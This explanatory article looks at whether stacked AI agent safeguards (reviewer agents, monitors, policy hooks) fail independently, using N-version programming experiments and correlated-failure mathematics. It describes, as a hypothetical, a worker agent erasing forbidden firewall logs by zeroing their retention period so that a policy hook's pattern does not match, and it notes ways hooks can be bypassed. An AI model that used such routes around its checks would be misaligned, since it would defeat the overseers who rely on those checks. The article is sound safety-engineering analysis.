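# Are safety refusals independent when many agents share the same underlying model?

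## Layered refusals and the assumption that their errors multiply

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or an email account, that let it act as well as write. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. An agent can refuse by declining in text or by not doing what was asked. No model refuses everything it should, so organisations that run agents add further checks, such as a second agent that reviews the first one's work or a program that inspects each command before it runs. A layer is any component that can stop a request or an action, and the stack is all the layers that a request or action must pass.

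Security engineers call layering safeguards defence in depth, and part of its appeal is that the layers' error rates should multiply. If each of two layers lets through one harmful request in ten, the two together should let through one in a hundred. That holds only if the layers' mistakes are independent. Many systems run several agents on one underlying model, and because those agents share the same training, they may well miss the same harmful requests. The one-in-a-hundred figure therefore needs checking before anyone relies on it.

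### Why organisations add layers

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom argue for layered controls. They reason that the failure of any component, whether AI or ordinary software, could compromise the whole agent system, so controls should overlap to avoid a single point of failure. They recommend controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, including user inputs and tool calls, and strict boundaries where one agent hands work to another. They also recommend that multiple agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human approve high-stakes actions as well.

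Direct evidence also shows that one safeguard is too few. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still get past models' safeguards about half the time. They point out that if one safeguard fails, another may still succeed.

This reasoning doesn't require the layers to be independent. A second layer that catches anything the first misses makes the system safer, and neither document estimates by how much. Independence becomes an issue when someone tries to quantify the gain. The definition of a second layer also matters, because two copies of one model would satisfy the agencies' recommendation of approval by multiple agents, as worded.

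### A worker, a reviewer and a policy hook

The following example is invented, though it borrows its request from a scenario in the agencies' guidance. A company uses a worker agent to maintain its computers. Company policy forbids agents to delete firewall logs, because investigators need them after a break-in. An employee asks the worker to install this week's security patches on every machine and, while it is at it, to clear out the old firewall logs. The patches are routine and the deletion breaks the policy. Three layers stand between the request and the logs:

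1. The worker reads the request. It can decline the deletion in text, or install the patches and leave the logs alone. Either is a refusal.
2. If the worker goes ahead, it proposes a command. A reviewer agent, which is a separate session of the same model with instructions to enforce company policy, reads the request and the command, and approves or rejects.
3. If the reviewer approves, the software that hosts the agents passes the command to a policy hook. The hook compares the command with a list of forbidden patterns, one of which covers any deletion in the firewall log folder. On a match, the command does not run.

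A layer misses when it lets through something it should have stopped, and a joint miss is when two or more layers miss the same case. In this system, the logs disappear only if all three layers miss. For example, the worker and the reviewer could both take the request for ordinary housekeeping. The hook would block a plain delete command whatever the reason for it, but the worker could instead set the logs' retention period to zero days, which erases the same files without matching the hook's pattern.

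The opposite error is a false refusal, in which a layer stops a harmless request. False refusals accumulate as the stack grows, since any single layer can cause one. Three layers that each wrongly stop 2% of harmless requests will together stop up to 6%. Overlap lowers that total, to 2% if all three layers stop the same harmless requests.

Some layers can also pass a case to a person, which complicates the definition of a miss. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested several language models on agent actions and allowed them to answer "review", meaning that a human should decide. One model gave that answer on 47 of the 560 actions it should have blocked. Those 47 count as caught if a human is there to review them and as missed if nobody is. Yang reports every result under both readings.

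### Judges, monitors and two kinds of hook

The reviewer in the example is a judge, a general language model instructed to decide whether an action should go ahead. A monitor is more specialised, a classifier or probe trained to flag harmful requests or responses. A probe does this using the model's internal activity. A policy hook is a check that software outside the agent runs before an action executes, and it may or may not involve a model.

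Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks*, which documents hooks in its coding agent Claude Code, describes both kinds. A command hook runs a script, such as a sample that denies any shell command containing "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it. A prompt hook sends the proposed action to a Claude model, which returns yes or no. An experimental agent hook lets the model use tools to investigate over several turns first. When several hooks check the same action, the most restrictive answer applies.

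How much protection a hook adds to a stack depends on whether it runs a script or calls a model. A script that matches patterns gives the same answer however persuasive the request was. A hook that calls a model relies on that model's judgment, and if the same model already runs the worker and the reviewer, the company has added a third copy of it. The hook in the running example applies fixed rules.

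Fixed rules also fail. Another of Anthropic's sample scripts stops the agent's editing tools from changing certain protected files, but the agent can still change them through shell commands. If a script exits with an unexpected error code, the action will proceed on most events unless someone has configured the hook to block on failure. These failures have little to do with whether a language model found the request acceptable, which is the main reason to hope that they occur in different cases from the model's failures.

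### The multiplication argument

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general argument that if layers fail independently, the probability that an attack succeeds is the product of each layer's probability of missing it. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks should together miss 1%, and a third such layer should reduce that to 0.1%.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they coincide perfectly, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing. The paper is about methods of making AI systems safe in general, but the same arithmetic applies to checks on an agent.

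Two layers are independent if knowing that one missed a case does not change the probability that the other missed it. For the worker and the reviewer, this means that the reviewer must miss the same share of the prohibited requests that got past the worker as it misses of prohibited requests in general, which can be tested. This condition is hard to meet because the only prohibited requests that reach the reviewer are ones that a copy of the same model has already accepted. Even if the reviewer's miss rate on a general test set is accurately measured at 10%, multiplying it by the worker's miss rate may therefore give the wrong estimate of how often both fail.

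Authors who recommend stacking safeguards sometimes state the assumption outright. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) argues that stacked safeguards should work because their mistakes are "likely to be uncorrelated". Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, object that writers on the subject infer this from how different the safeguards look, without measuring it.

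### The exact formula for two layers

Multiplication is a special case of a formula that holds whether or not the layers are independent. Suppose that testers give two layers the same set of prohibited cases and write down a 1 for each miss and a 0 for each catch. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two miss rates. The miss correlation, φ (phi), is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ones and zeros. Then, as Alotaibi and Ahmed set out:

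joint miss = p₁·p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

The covariance of the two columns is the joint miss rate minus p₁·p₂, and a column of ones and zeros with average p has variance p(1−p). The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. Solving for the joint miss rate gives the formula, which is exact.

With p₁ = p₂ = 0.1, the product is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09, so the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09φ. For the worker and the reviewer, leaving the hook aside:

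| φ | Joint miss rate | Reviewer's miss rate on what the worker missed | Out of 1,000 prohibited requests, stopped by the reviewer after a worker miss | Out of 1,000, past both agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 90 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 45 | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 0 | 100 |

In the middle row, where the correlation is 0.5, the reviewer still stops 45 requests that would otherwise have gone through, which may well justify its cost. Positive correlation shrinks the benefit of a second layer, and removes it only when the second layer misses everything the first one missed. But a company that multiplied the two agents' miss rates would expect 10 requests in 1,000 to get past both, when the real number would be 55. The error also carries through the rest of the stack. If the policy hook misses 10% and is truly independent of both agents, the whole system lets through 0.55%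 of prohibited requests, rather than the 0.1% calculated by multiplying all three miss rates.

Even a small correlation between layers can greatly increase the joint miss rate, especially when each layer rarely misses. At miss rates of 10%, a φ of 0.11 doubles the joint miss rate. At miss rates of 1%, multiplying them gives one joint miss in 10,000 cases, but a φ of 0.1 raises that to about eleven. φ can also be negative if the layers tend to miss different cases. At miss rates of 10%, a φ of about −0.11 would mean no joint misses.

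The formula describes two layers facing the same case, but in a working system each layer may change what the next one receives. In the example, the reviewer reads both the employee's request and the worker's command, while the hook receives only the command. The value of φ may also differ from one set of test cases to another. With three layers, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all three miss together, so those cases have to be counted directly.

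### Independent construction, operation and failure

People call layers "independent" in three senses. Layers are built independently if different people made them, from different code or training. They operate independently if they run separately, so that one layer's output or breakdown does not affect another. They fail independently if one layer's failure does not change the probability that another fails. Multiplying their error rates requires this third kind of independence, which the first two do not guarantee.

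Suppose that the company runs the worker and the reviewer on separate machines, with no shared memory, and hides the worker's reasoning from the reviewer. This reasonable precaution prevents the worker from persuading the reviewer, and the two agents then operate independently, or nearly so. But they are still the same model. If training left that model inclined to treat log deletion as housekeeping, both agents have that inclination and can make the same mistake without communicating. This is a common-mode failure, in which several layers fail on the same case because of something they share. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the main ways in which multi-agent systems fail, under the name "monoculture collapse". *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the same reasoning to software that AI systems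 write, defend and test, arguing that if every stage shares a blind spot, no later stage can catch it.

Even layers built separately can fail together, because some requests are misleading enough to fool almost any checker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains figures that show a human and a model failing together. The company had 1,053 paid testers each work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, and an automated classifier given the same commands blocked 937. The classifier alone caught 800 and the testers alone caught 6, so 110 got past both.

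Anthropic published these counts to compare the classifier with human review, but they can also be used to calculate φ. The classifier missed 116 commands. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of those commands, given their overall catch rate of 13.6%, but they caught only 6. The correlation is only about 0.09, but that is more than half of the maximum possible here. As Alotaibi and Ahmed note, φ cannot reach 1 when two layers have different miss rates, and with rates of 86% and 11% its maximum is about 0.14. Six catches is a small number, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a person and a classifier are about as different in construction as two layers can be, and by this estimate the overlap in their misses eliminated more than half of the catches the person would otherwise have added. Experiments with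 separately written computer programs tested whether errors are independent when all the layers are software.

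## What happened when independently written programs were tested together

In the late 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, a way of protecting critical systems from programming mistakes. Several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. All the versions run on every input, and a voter takes the answer that most of them give. A mistake in one version does no harm on inputs that the other versions handle correctly.

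The expected gain from running independently written programs together comes from multiplying their failure probabilities, as with stacked safeguards. By the mid-1980s, engineers were running pairs of programs in the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in railway signalling around Gothenburg, where the signals turned red if the two programs disagreed.

### The 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, ran the first experiment designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program in Pascal for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside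 a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities exposed by an earlier experiment.

The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. They received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs for debugging, and each program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Each program got a different set of 200, because a common test might have filtered out mistakes that several programs shared. All 27 programs then ran on the same one million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

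Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the other 21 each failed between 2 and 9,656 times. The average over all 27 was about 702 failures per million inputs, and 23 programs were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, which engineers call coincident failures. Exactly two programs failed on 551 of these inputs, three failed on 343, and eight failed on two.

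Some coincident failures would occur by chance even if the versions were independent, so the test compares the observed number with the number that chance would produce. Let p₁ to p₂₇ be the versions' failure rates. Under independence, the probability that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)

The probability P₁ that exactly one version fails is the sum, over all versions, of P₀·pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ). Whatever remains is the probability of a coincident failure, P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. Multiplying P by the number of inputs, n, gives the expected count, and the test statistic measures how far the observed count K lies from it in standard deviations:

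z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

The published failure rates give an nP of about 127, as does Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The standard deviation is about 11, so 1,255 is roughly 100 standard deviations above nP. Knight and Leveson reported z = 100.51; a value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

### Mistakes that crossed universities

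In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, which counts against the suspicion that students at the same university had learned the same bad habits. In one extreme case from their table of joint failures, version 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 inputs on which version 8, from Virginia, failed. If the two versions failed independently, fewer than one joint failure would be expected. The correlation φ between them is about 0.59, the highest value possible given their different failure rates. Version 20 would therefore catch none of version 8's failures if it were added as a check, although version 8 would catch the other 613 failures of version 20.

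One of the shared faults was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle formed at one point by the lines to the other two. The points lie on a line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another because the surrounding code differed, but the first version failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson attributed the fault to a poor grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear on this.

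Shared faults and shared failures were only loosely related. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is untrue on a computer with limited precision. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times for this reason, but the fault made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. In a later analysis of the same programs, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) also found apparently different logical errors that produced correlated failures, which they took as a sign that some special cases are difficult in several parts of the problem at once. Finding different mistakes in two programs is therefore weak evidence that they will fail on different inputs.

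About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of any problem may be harder than others, and that compilers and testing may catch mostly idiosyncratic mistakes, leaving the misconceptions that many people share. If so, careful testing would lower each program's failure rate while making the remaining failures more alike.

### The critics and the reply

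Most of the criticism came from Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after they first presented the results.

Critics mainly complained that the students had followed a casual classroom process, and that proper N-version programming would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the method as its proponents had published it. They pointed out that their versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one of Kelly's experiments, though they conceded that Kelly may have chosen harder test cases. Joseph objected that 200 acceptance inputs were far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed, and said they had deliberately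 kept the acceptance test short to avoid removing the faults they wanted to study.

Avizienis and Lyu also thought the problem was too small to allow much diversity. Its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 in their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed the algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ. All the experiments in dispute had used students. Faults written by one participant with more than ten years of professional experience caused failures that coincided with those of a student who had none.

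The critics' best evidence was that the UCLA team had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. That figure counts similar mistakes in the code, and the UCLA team had not published a test of whether its programs failed on the same inputs. The 1986 programs had already shown that the two measures can differ greatly. A NASA group that included Kelly did run such a test, on 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected independence.

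Knight and Leveson concluded that the independence assumption did not hold for the one problem they had studied, so predictions based on it might be too optimistic. They advised against relying on N-version programming in crucial systems where the safety analysis had assumed independence, and suggested that a designer might still reach the required reliability by using more versions and a model that allows for coincident errors. Many later accounts suggest that they claimed more than this, but they did not say that the technique fails to improve reliability or that nobody should use it.

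### Evidence from other programming experiments

In *Review of Software Design Diversity*, Bishop (1995) assessed the experiments done by then and concluded that nobody could assume separately written programs fail independently. He said Knight and Leveson had helped the field by showing this. He noted that theoretical work had reached the same conclusion, because any variation in difficulty between inputs makes failures coincide more often than independence would predict.

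He also gave a reason to think that the anti-missile problem exaggerates the effect. Its specification joins many conditions with a logical "or", so an output is true if any one of several conditions is true. If a program gets one condition wrong, the mistake is masked unless all the other conditions are false. The inputs that make them false are the same for every program, so two unrelated mistakes tend to cause failures on the same inputs. Bishop's analysis indicated that this mechanism alone could raise coincident failures ten- or a hundredfold, enough to account for the roughly tenfold excess of 1986. But masking cannot fully explain coincident failures, because NASA's problem left little room for it, and a vote among three of the NASA programs still failed only about four times less often than a single program.

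The best result for the critics' side came later, from a team that included Lyu. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, had 34 teams of four students in Hong Kong write the program that NASA had used, from a corrected specification and with about 1,200 acceptance tests. On 100,000 further inputs, only four of the 34 versions failed, and there were 57 coincident failures. The four failure rates imply about 62 under independence, so the overall total was close to what independent programs would produce. Individual pairs differed more from chance. Versions 22 and 34 failed together 25 times, where chance would give about eight, and versions 22 and 29 never failed together, where chance would give about 17. With so few faulty programs, the overall agreement with independence may be partly luck. Cai and colleagues credited their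 low number of coincident failures to a stable specification, better training and a cleaner process, and their data suggest that the amount of correlation depends on how people build the versions.

### The repetition with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment using AI coding agents, which have made it cheap to write many versions of a program. They gave the original specification to five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) running 23 models, and asked each model for a version in each of Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-input acceptance test. Most of the other attempts produced no program or one that crashed immediately. The researchers then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs, using the same definition of failure as in 1986.

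More than half of the admitted programs, 27, never failed. The independence model predicted 115.36 coincident failures, but Ron and colleagues observed 429 (z = 29.20). They calculated φ for each pair of programs in which both had failed at least once. Of the 146 such pairs written in different programming languages, 81 had a φ of 1, meaning that the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Pairs from different agent systems failed identically only a little less often (87 of 158) than pairs from the same system (34 of 52).

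Most of this overlap came from a mistake about circles. Two of the 15 conditions require the program to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle containing all three points, but many of the programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three. When the points form an obtuse triangle, the circumcircle is larger than necessary, so a program that uses it can report that the points do not fit when they do. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several vendors' agents. Ron and colleagues list the shared specification, overlapping training data and overlapping model ancestry among the possible causes, but their design cannot separate them.

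Ron and colleagues then tested whether voting still helped. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and counted an input as failed when at least two of the three got it wrong. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the groups never failed. The researchers call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with agents is a useful strategy.

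One very poor program failed 10,469 times and contributes 218 of the 387 failures in the single-program average. Any two better programs outvote it, which accounts for most of the improvement. Voting did little against mistakes shared by a majority of a group. Eighteen of the programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times, and the published counts are consistent with all 18 failing on the same 419 inputs. The 5,406 groups containing at least two of those programs would then fail on all 419, giving an average of 130.96 failures across all groups, almost exactly what Ron and colleagues found.

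### Failure independence in other generated code

The anti-missile problem is a single task, and Bishop's point about masking applies to the repeated experiment as much as to the original. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. They chose problems of medium difficulty and discarded any program that failed three basic tests, much as an acceptance test would. For each pair of faulty programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, the share rose to about 72%.

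They also measured what the overlap cost. A single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time, and a vote among five raised that to 91%. To put this in proportion, Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much voting would have gained if the failures had been independent, and what fraction of that gain the real programs achieved:

| Programs in the vote | Groups of three | Groups of five |
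|---|---|---|
| All groups | 43% | 44% |
| All from the same model | 27% | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |
| All from the same style of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 44% | 44% |

The rows about models and prompts are most relevant to the invented company's worker and reviewer, which run on one model with different instructions. In this study, changing the prompt barely made failures more independent, while changing the model helped noticeably more. Even so, the best pair of models was 97% reliable, compared with 98% for the strongest model alone. None of the twelve models was among the largest frontier models, so these percentages may not apply to current systems. The stronger models had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones, but repeated programs from any one model still failed in similar ways.

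Reading the faulty code also showed that failures that look different can have the same cause. In one problem, 34 partly correct programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, and most of them came from the same error in reasoning. The programs used only overall quantities, such as the dimensions of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it.

Both of these studies used voting, but a stack of safeguards is more like a pair of programs that fails only when both fail. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) measured such pairs in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*. They used thousands of programs that people had written for three short contest problems before language models existed, and generated thousands more with 14 models. On one problem, they compared pools whose programs failed on one input in 10,000 on average.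 If failures were independent, a pair would be 10,000 times as reliable as a single program. Pairs of human-written programs were 168 times as reliable, pairs of generated programs about 3,300 times, and pairs with one of each about 6,300 times.

Some of the mixed pairs on that problem were more reliable than independence would predict, because the generated programs tended to do well on inputs where the human-written programs failed. On another problem, where the programs failed on only one input in 100,000, independence would have made pairs 100,000 times as reliable as single programs, but mixed pairs were only about 400 times as reliable. Many programs in these pools were also perfect, and a pair that contains a perfect program never fails. The results therefore show that a well-chosen second layer can make a system much more reliable, but they don't provide a standard discount to apply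 to the independence figure for a new system.

### Where the comparison with refusals holds

The students in Virginia did not know the students in Irvine, and the coding agents did not exchange code, yet their programs shared failures. A worker and a reviewer that run on one model share much more than the students did, so there is less reason to expect them to fail independently. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), agents built on the same base model may show correlated failures, but evidence from deployed systems remains limited. The programming experiments are useful partly because they show what such evidence would look like, namely counts of joint failures on a common set of cases.

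A large part of the overlap in failures remained even when programs came from different universities or vendors, or were written in different programming languages. Such labels are therefore an unreliable measure of diversity, even when they seem like good reasons to expect different failures. Researchers have also found that different models often give the same wrong answers to questions that don't involve code.

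### Where it breaks down

N-version systems usually vote, and a vote among three fails when two of them are wrong. A stack has an advantage because a single refusal may be enough to stop an action, in which case a harmful action gets through only if every layer misses it. The published counts allow an estimate of how much this would have helped with the two sets of anti-missile programs. An input on which k programs fail is a joint failure for k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Adding these up over the 1,255 inputs of 1986 and dividing by the 351 possible pairs gives an average of 13 joint failures per pair. The estimate for the agents' programs assumes the 18 programs with 419 shared failures.

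| Average failures per million inputs | Students' programs | Agents' programs |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 387 |
| Vote among three | 37 | 131 |
| Two programs, failing only if both fail | 13 | about 57 |
| The same two, if independent | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Adding a second student program would have cut failures by a factor of more than 50, compared with about 1,900 if the programs had failed independently. The result looks worse for the agents' programs, and even their figure overstates the benefit to expect for refusals, because 27 of the 48 programs were flawless on these inputs and no known model refuses everything it should. Excluding the flawless programs and one very poor one, the other 20 failed an average of about 406 times. A pair of these would have failed together about 337 times, so the second program would have stopped only about one failure in six.

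Letting any layer stop an action leads to more false refusals, whereas voting tends to suppress them. The engineers of the Gothenburg railway could accept red signals whenever two programs disagreed, because a stopped train is usually safe. A company may find it harder to accept agents that stop work at every disagreement.

Another difference is that a program gives the same answer each time it gets the same input. Inputs near a failing one usually fail too. Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, reported work with Paul Ammann that mapped these regions of failing inputs for some of the 1986 programs. At the resolution they used, they found no correct answers inside the regions. A program could recover only if something moved the input out of the region, for instance by shifting each radar point a tiny distance and running the program again.

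Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. Two copies of one model can therefore disagree about the same request, unlike two copies of one program. This gives the second copy some chance of catching what the first missed, and that chance depends on how the probability of a miss varies between requests. But randomness does not guarantee much of a gain. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) combined three models whose answers varied between runs. Voting protected against the weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one.

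The programming experiments also drew their inputs at random, which makes shared failures look rarer than they would be under attack. The 419 inputs on which so many of the agents' programs failed were about one in 2,400 of those tested, so a system that receives only random inputs would seldom encounter them. An attacker has no reason to choose requests at random, and can resend any harmful request that gets past every safeguard.

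## Calculating what another copy of the same model adds

Suppose a company has one agent that refuses most prohibited requests, and the company is considering adding another that runs on the same model. If the model has a 10% chance of missing each prohibited request, another copy works as well as an independent layer. If it misses the same 10% of requests every time, another copy adds nothing. In the 1980s, researchers trying to explain why separately written programs fail together worked out the mathematics for the cases in between.

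### Why separate copies still fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a large population of programmers who each write a program for the same task. They defined θ(x) as the proportion of these programs that would fail on the input x. Later writers call θ(x) the difficulty of x. For a language model, θ(x) is the probability that one copy misses the prohibited request x, or about the share of misses if the model were run on x many times.

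Their result takes four steps to derive:

1. Take one request, x. A single copy misses it with probability θ(x).
2. Run two copies on x separately, so that neither copy's random choices affect the other's. Both miss with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)².
3. Now let the requests vary, as they do in use, and write E[ ] for the average over requests, weighted by how often each one arrives. A single copy's overall miss rate is E[θ], and two copies both miss at the rate E[θ²].
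4. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging this gives

joint miss = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

A company that multiplies the two copies' miss rates gets (E[θ])². Because a variance cannot be negative, this product never overestimates the chance that two copies of one model both miss a request, and it is exact only if every request is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the same condition applies to any number of versions, and thought that equal difficulty was unlikely in most applications.

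Two similar coins illustrate the result. Each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another. Someone picks a condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, and neither toss influences the other, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, compared with 0.25 for independent coins.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the result by what an observer learns from a failure. An observer who already knows how difficult a request is learns nothing about one copy from seeing the other miss it. Without that knowledge, the miss is evidence that the request is difficult, so the other copy is more likely to miss it too. Among requests that one copy has missed, the other copy's miss rate is E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ].

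The variance also determines the miss correlation φ. For two copies with the same overall miss rate p,

φ = Var(θ) / (p(1 − p))

The added copy therefore stops a share (1 − p)(1 − φ) of the requests that the original copy missed. Here 1 − p is the added copy's catch rate when tested alone, and 1 − φ is the fraction of that rate that remains when it serves as a second layer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) applies a discount of the same form to a model that checks another model's work. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports a φ of 0.92 and advises against multiplying reliabilities across components that share a model. If two copies had equal miss rates and a φ of 0.92, the added copy's catch rate on requests the original missed would be only 8% of its catch rate alone.

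This problem remains even when the average miss rate is low. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with five possible inputs, in which every program correctly handles the same 99% of arriving inputs. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and a pair of programs fails together on 0.37%. Multiplying the individual failure rates would give 0.0034%, which is too low by a factor of about 110.

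In one respect, the theory fits language models better than the software it was developed for. Eckhardt and Lee treat the choice of who writes each program as random, so their formula gives the average over all pairs of programs that could exist. As they pointed out, two particular programs may never fail together because they have no failing inputs in common. Copies of a language model make new random choices on every request, so the formula describes the pair that the company actually runs. Difficulty is also much easier to measure for language models. Littlewood and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could estimate θ(x) for a real program, since this would take many independently developed versions. For a language model, a tester can estimate it by running the same request a hundred times.

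### A model with easy and hard requests

The following numbers are invented. On 90% of prohibited requests, a copy of the model misses with probability 0.01. These are the easy ones. On the other 10%, it misses with probability 0.9. Overall, one copy misses 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 9.9% of prohibited requests, close to the 10% of the company's worker in the earlier example. Two copies both miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 8.1%, and larger numbers of copies work the same way:

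| Copies | All of them miss | If they were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.98% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 0.097% |
| 10 | 3.5% | about one in 11 billion |

Almost all the requests that both copies miss are hard ones. When one copy misses a request, the probability that the request is hard rises from 10% to 91%, so the next copy misses 82% of the requests that the first one missed. The correlation between any two copies' misses is 0.80.

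Out of 10,000 prohibited requests, one copy misses 990. A second copy stops 179 of those, a third stops another 82, and the tenth stops 39. A company would need 22 copies to get the joint miss rate below 1%, although multiplying the individual miss rates gives a figure below 1% with only two. If all 22 copies check every request, the company pays for 22 model calls per request, including the harmless requests that make up most of the work.

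Ten copies still remove almost two thirds of the misses, which may be worth the money for a rare and very damaging action. But it would be wrong to report a miss rate of 0.98% for two copies.

### Requests that no copy refuses

In the example, even hard requests have a 10% chance of being refused on each run, so enough copies would stop nearly all of them. But there may be some requests that the model never refuses. For instance, it might not have learned that a certain kind of deletion is forbidden, and so approve it on every run.

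With n copies, the joint miss rate is E[θⁿ]. If θ(x) is below 1, then θ(x)ⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows. If θ(x) equals 1, it stays at 1. The joint miss rate therefore falls towards the share of requests that every copy always misses, and no number of copies can take it lower. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula with this property, for a model that makes repeated attempts at a step of reasoning. In terms of misses, if a share q of requests always gets through and a copy misses each of the others with the same probability ε, the rate for n copies is

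q + (1 − q)εⁿ

Testing copies in pairs can't show how high the floor is. Consider another invented model, whose copies always miss 7.9% of prohibited requests, always refuse 72%, and miss each of the remaining 20.1% with probability 0.099. One copy misses 9.9% and two copies both miss 8.1%, just as in the example with easy and hard requests. A tester who compared single copies and pairs could not tell the two models apart, but larger numbers of copies behave very differently:

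| Copies | Easy and hard requests | Some requests always missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 0.05% | 7.9% |

For the model in the right-hand column, a third copy adds almost nothing, and further copies are not worth paying for. Anchan and Sen make the same point about groups of copies that vote. The floor for these groups depends on the whole distribution of difficulty, so two distributions with the same correlation between pairs can have different floors.

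Running many copies narrows the possible values of the floor but doesn't quite determine it. With 32 copies, the model with easy and hard requests still lets through 0.34% of requests, although its floor is zero. For this reason, *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* warns against treating the share of problems still unsolved after 32 attempts as a floor. In practice the difference may not matter much, because if a copy misses a request 99.9% of the time, it would take almost 700 copies to have an even chance of at least one refusal.

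*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) shows what such a floor might look like in real data. Nine language-model judges labelled the same items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Each judge answered only once, so the data don't show whether a tenth judge would also have failed on those 51 items, but a company would be unwise to count on a tenth getting them right.

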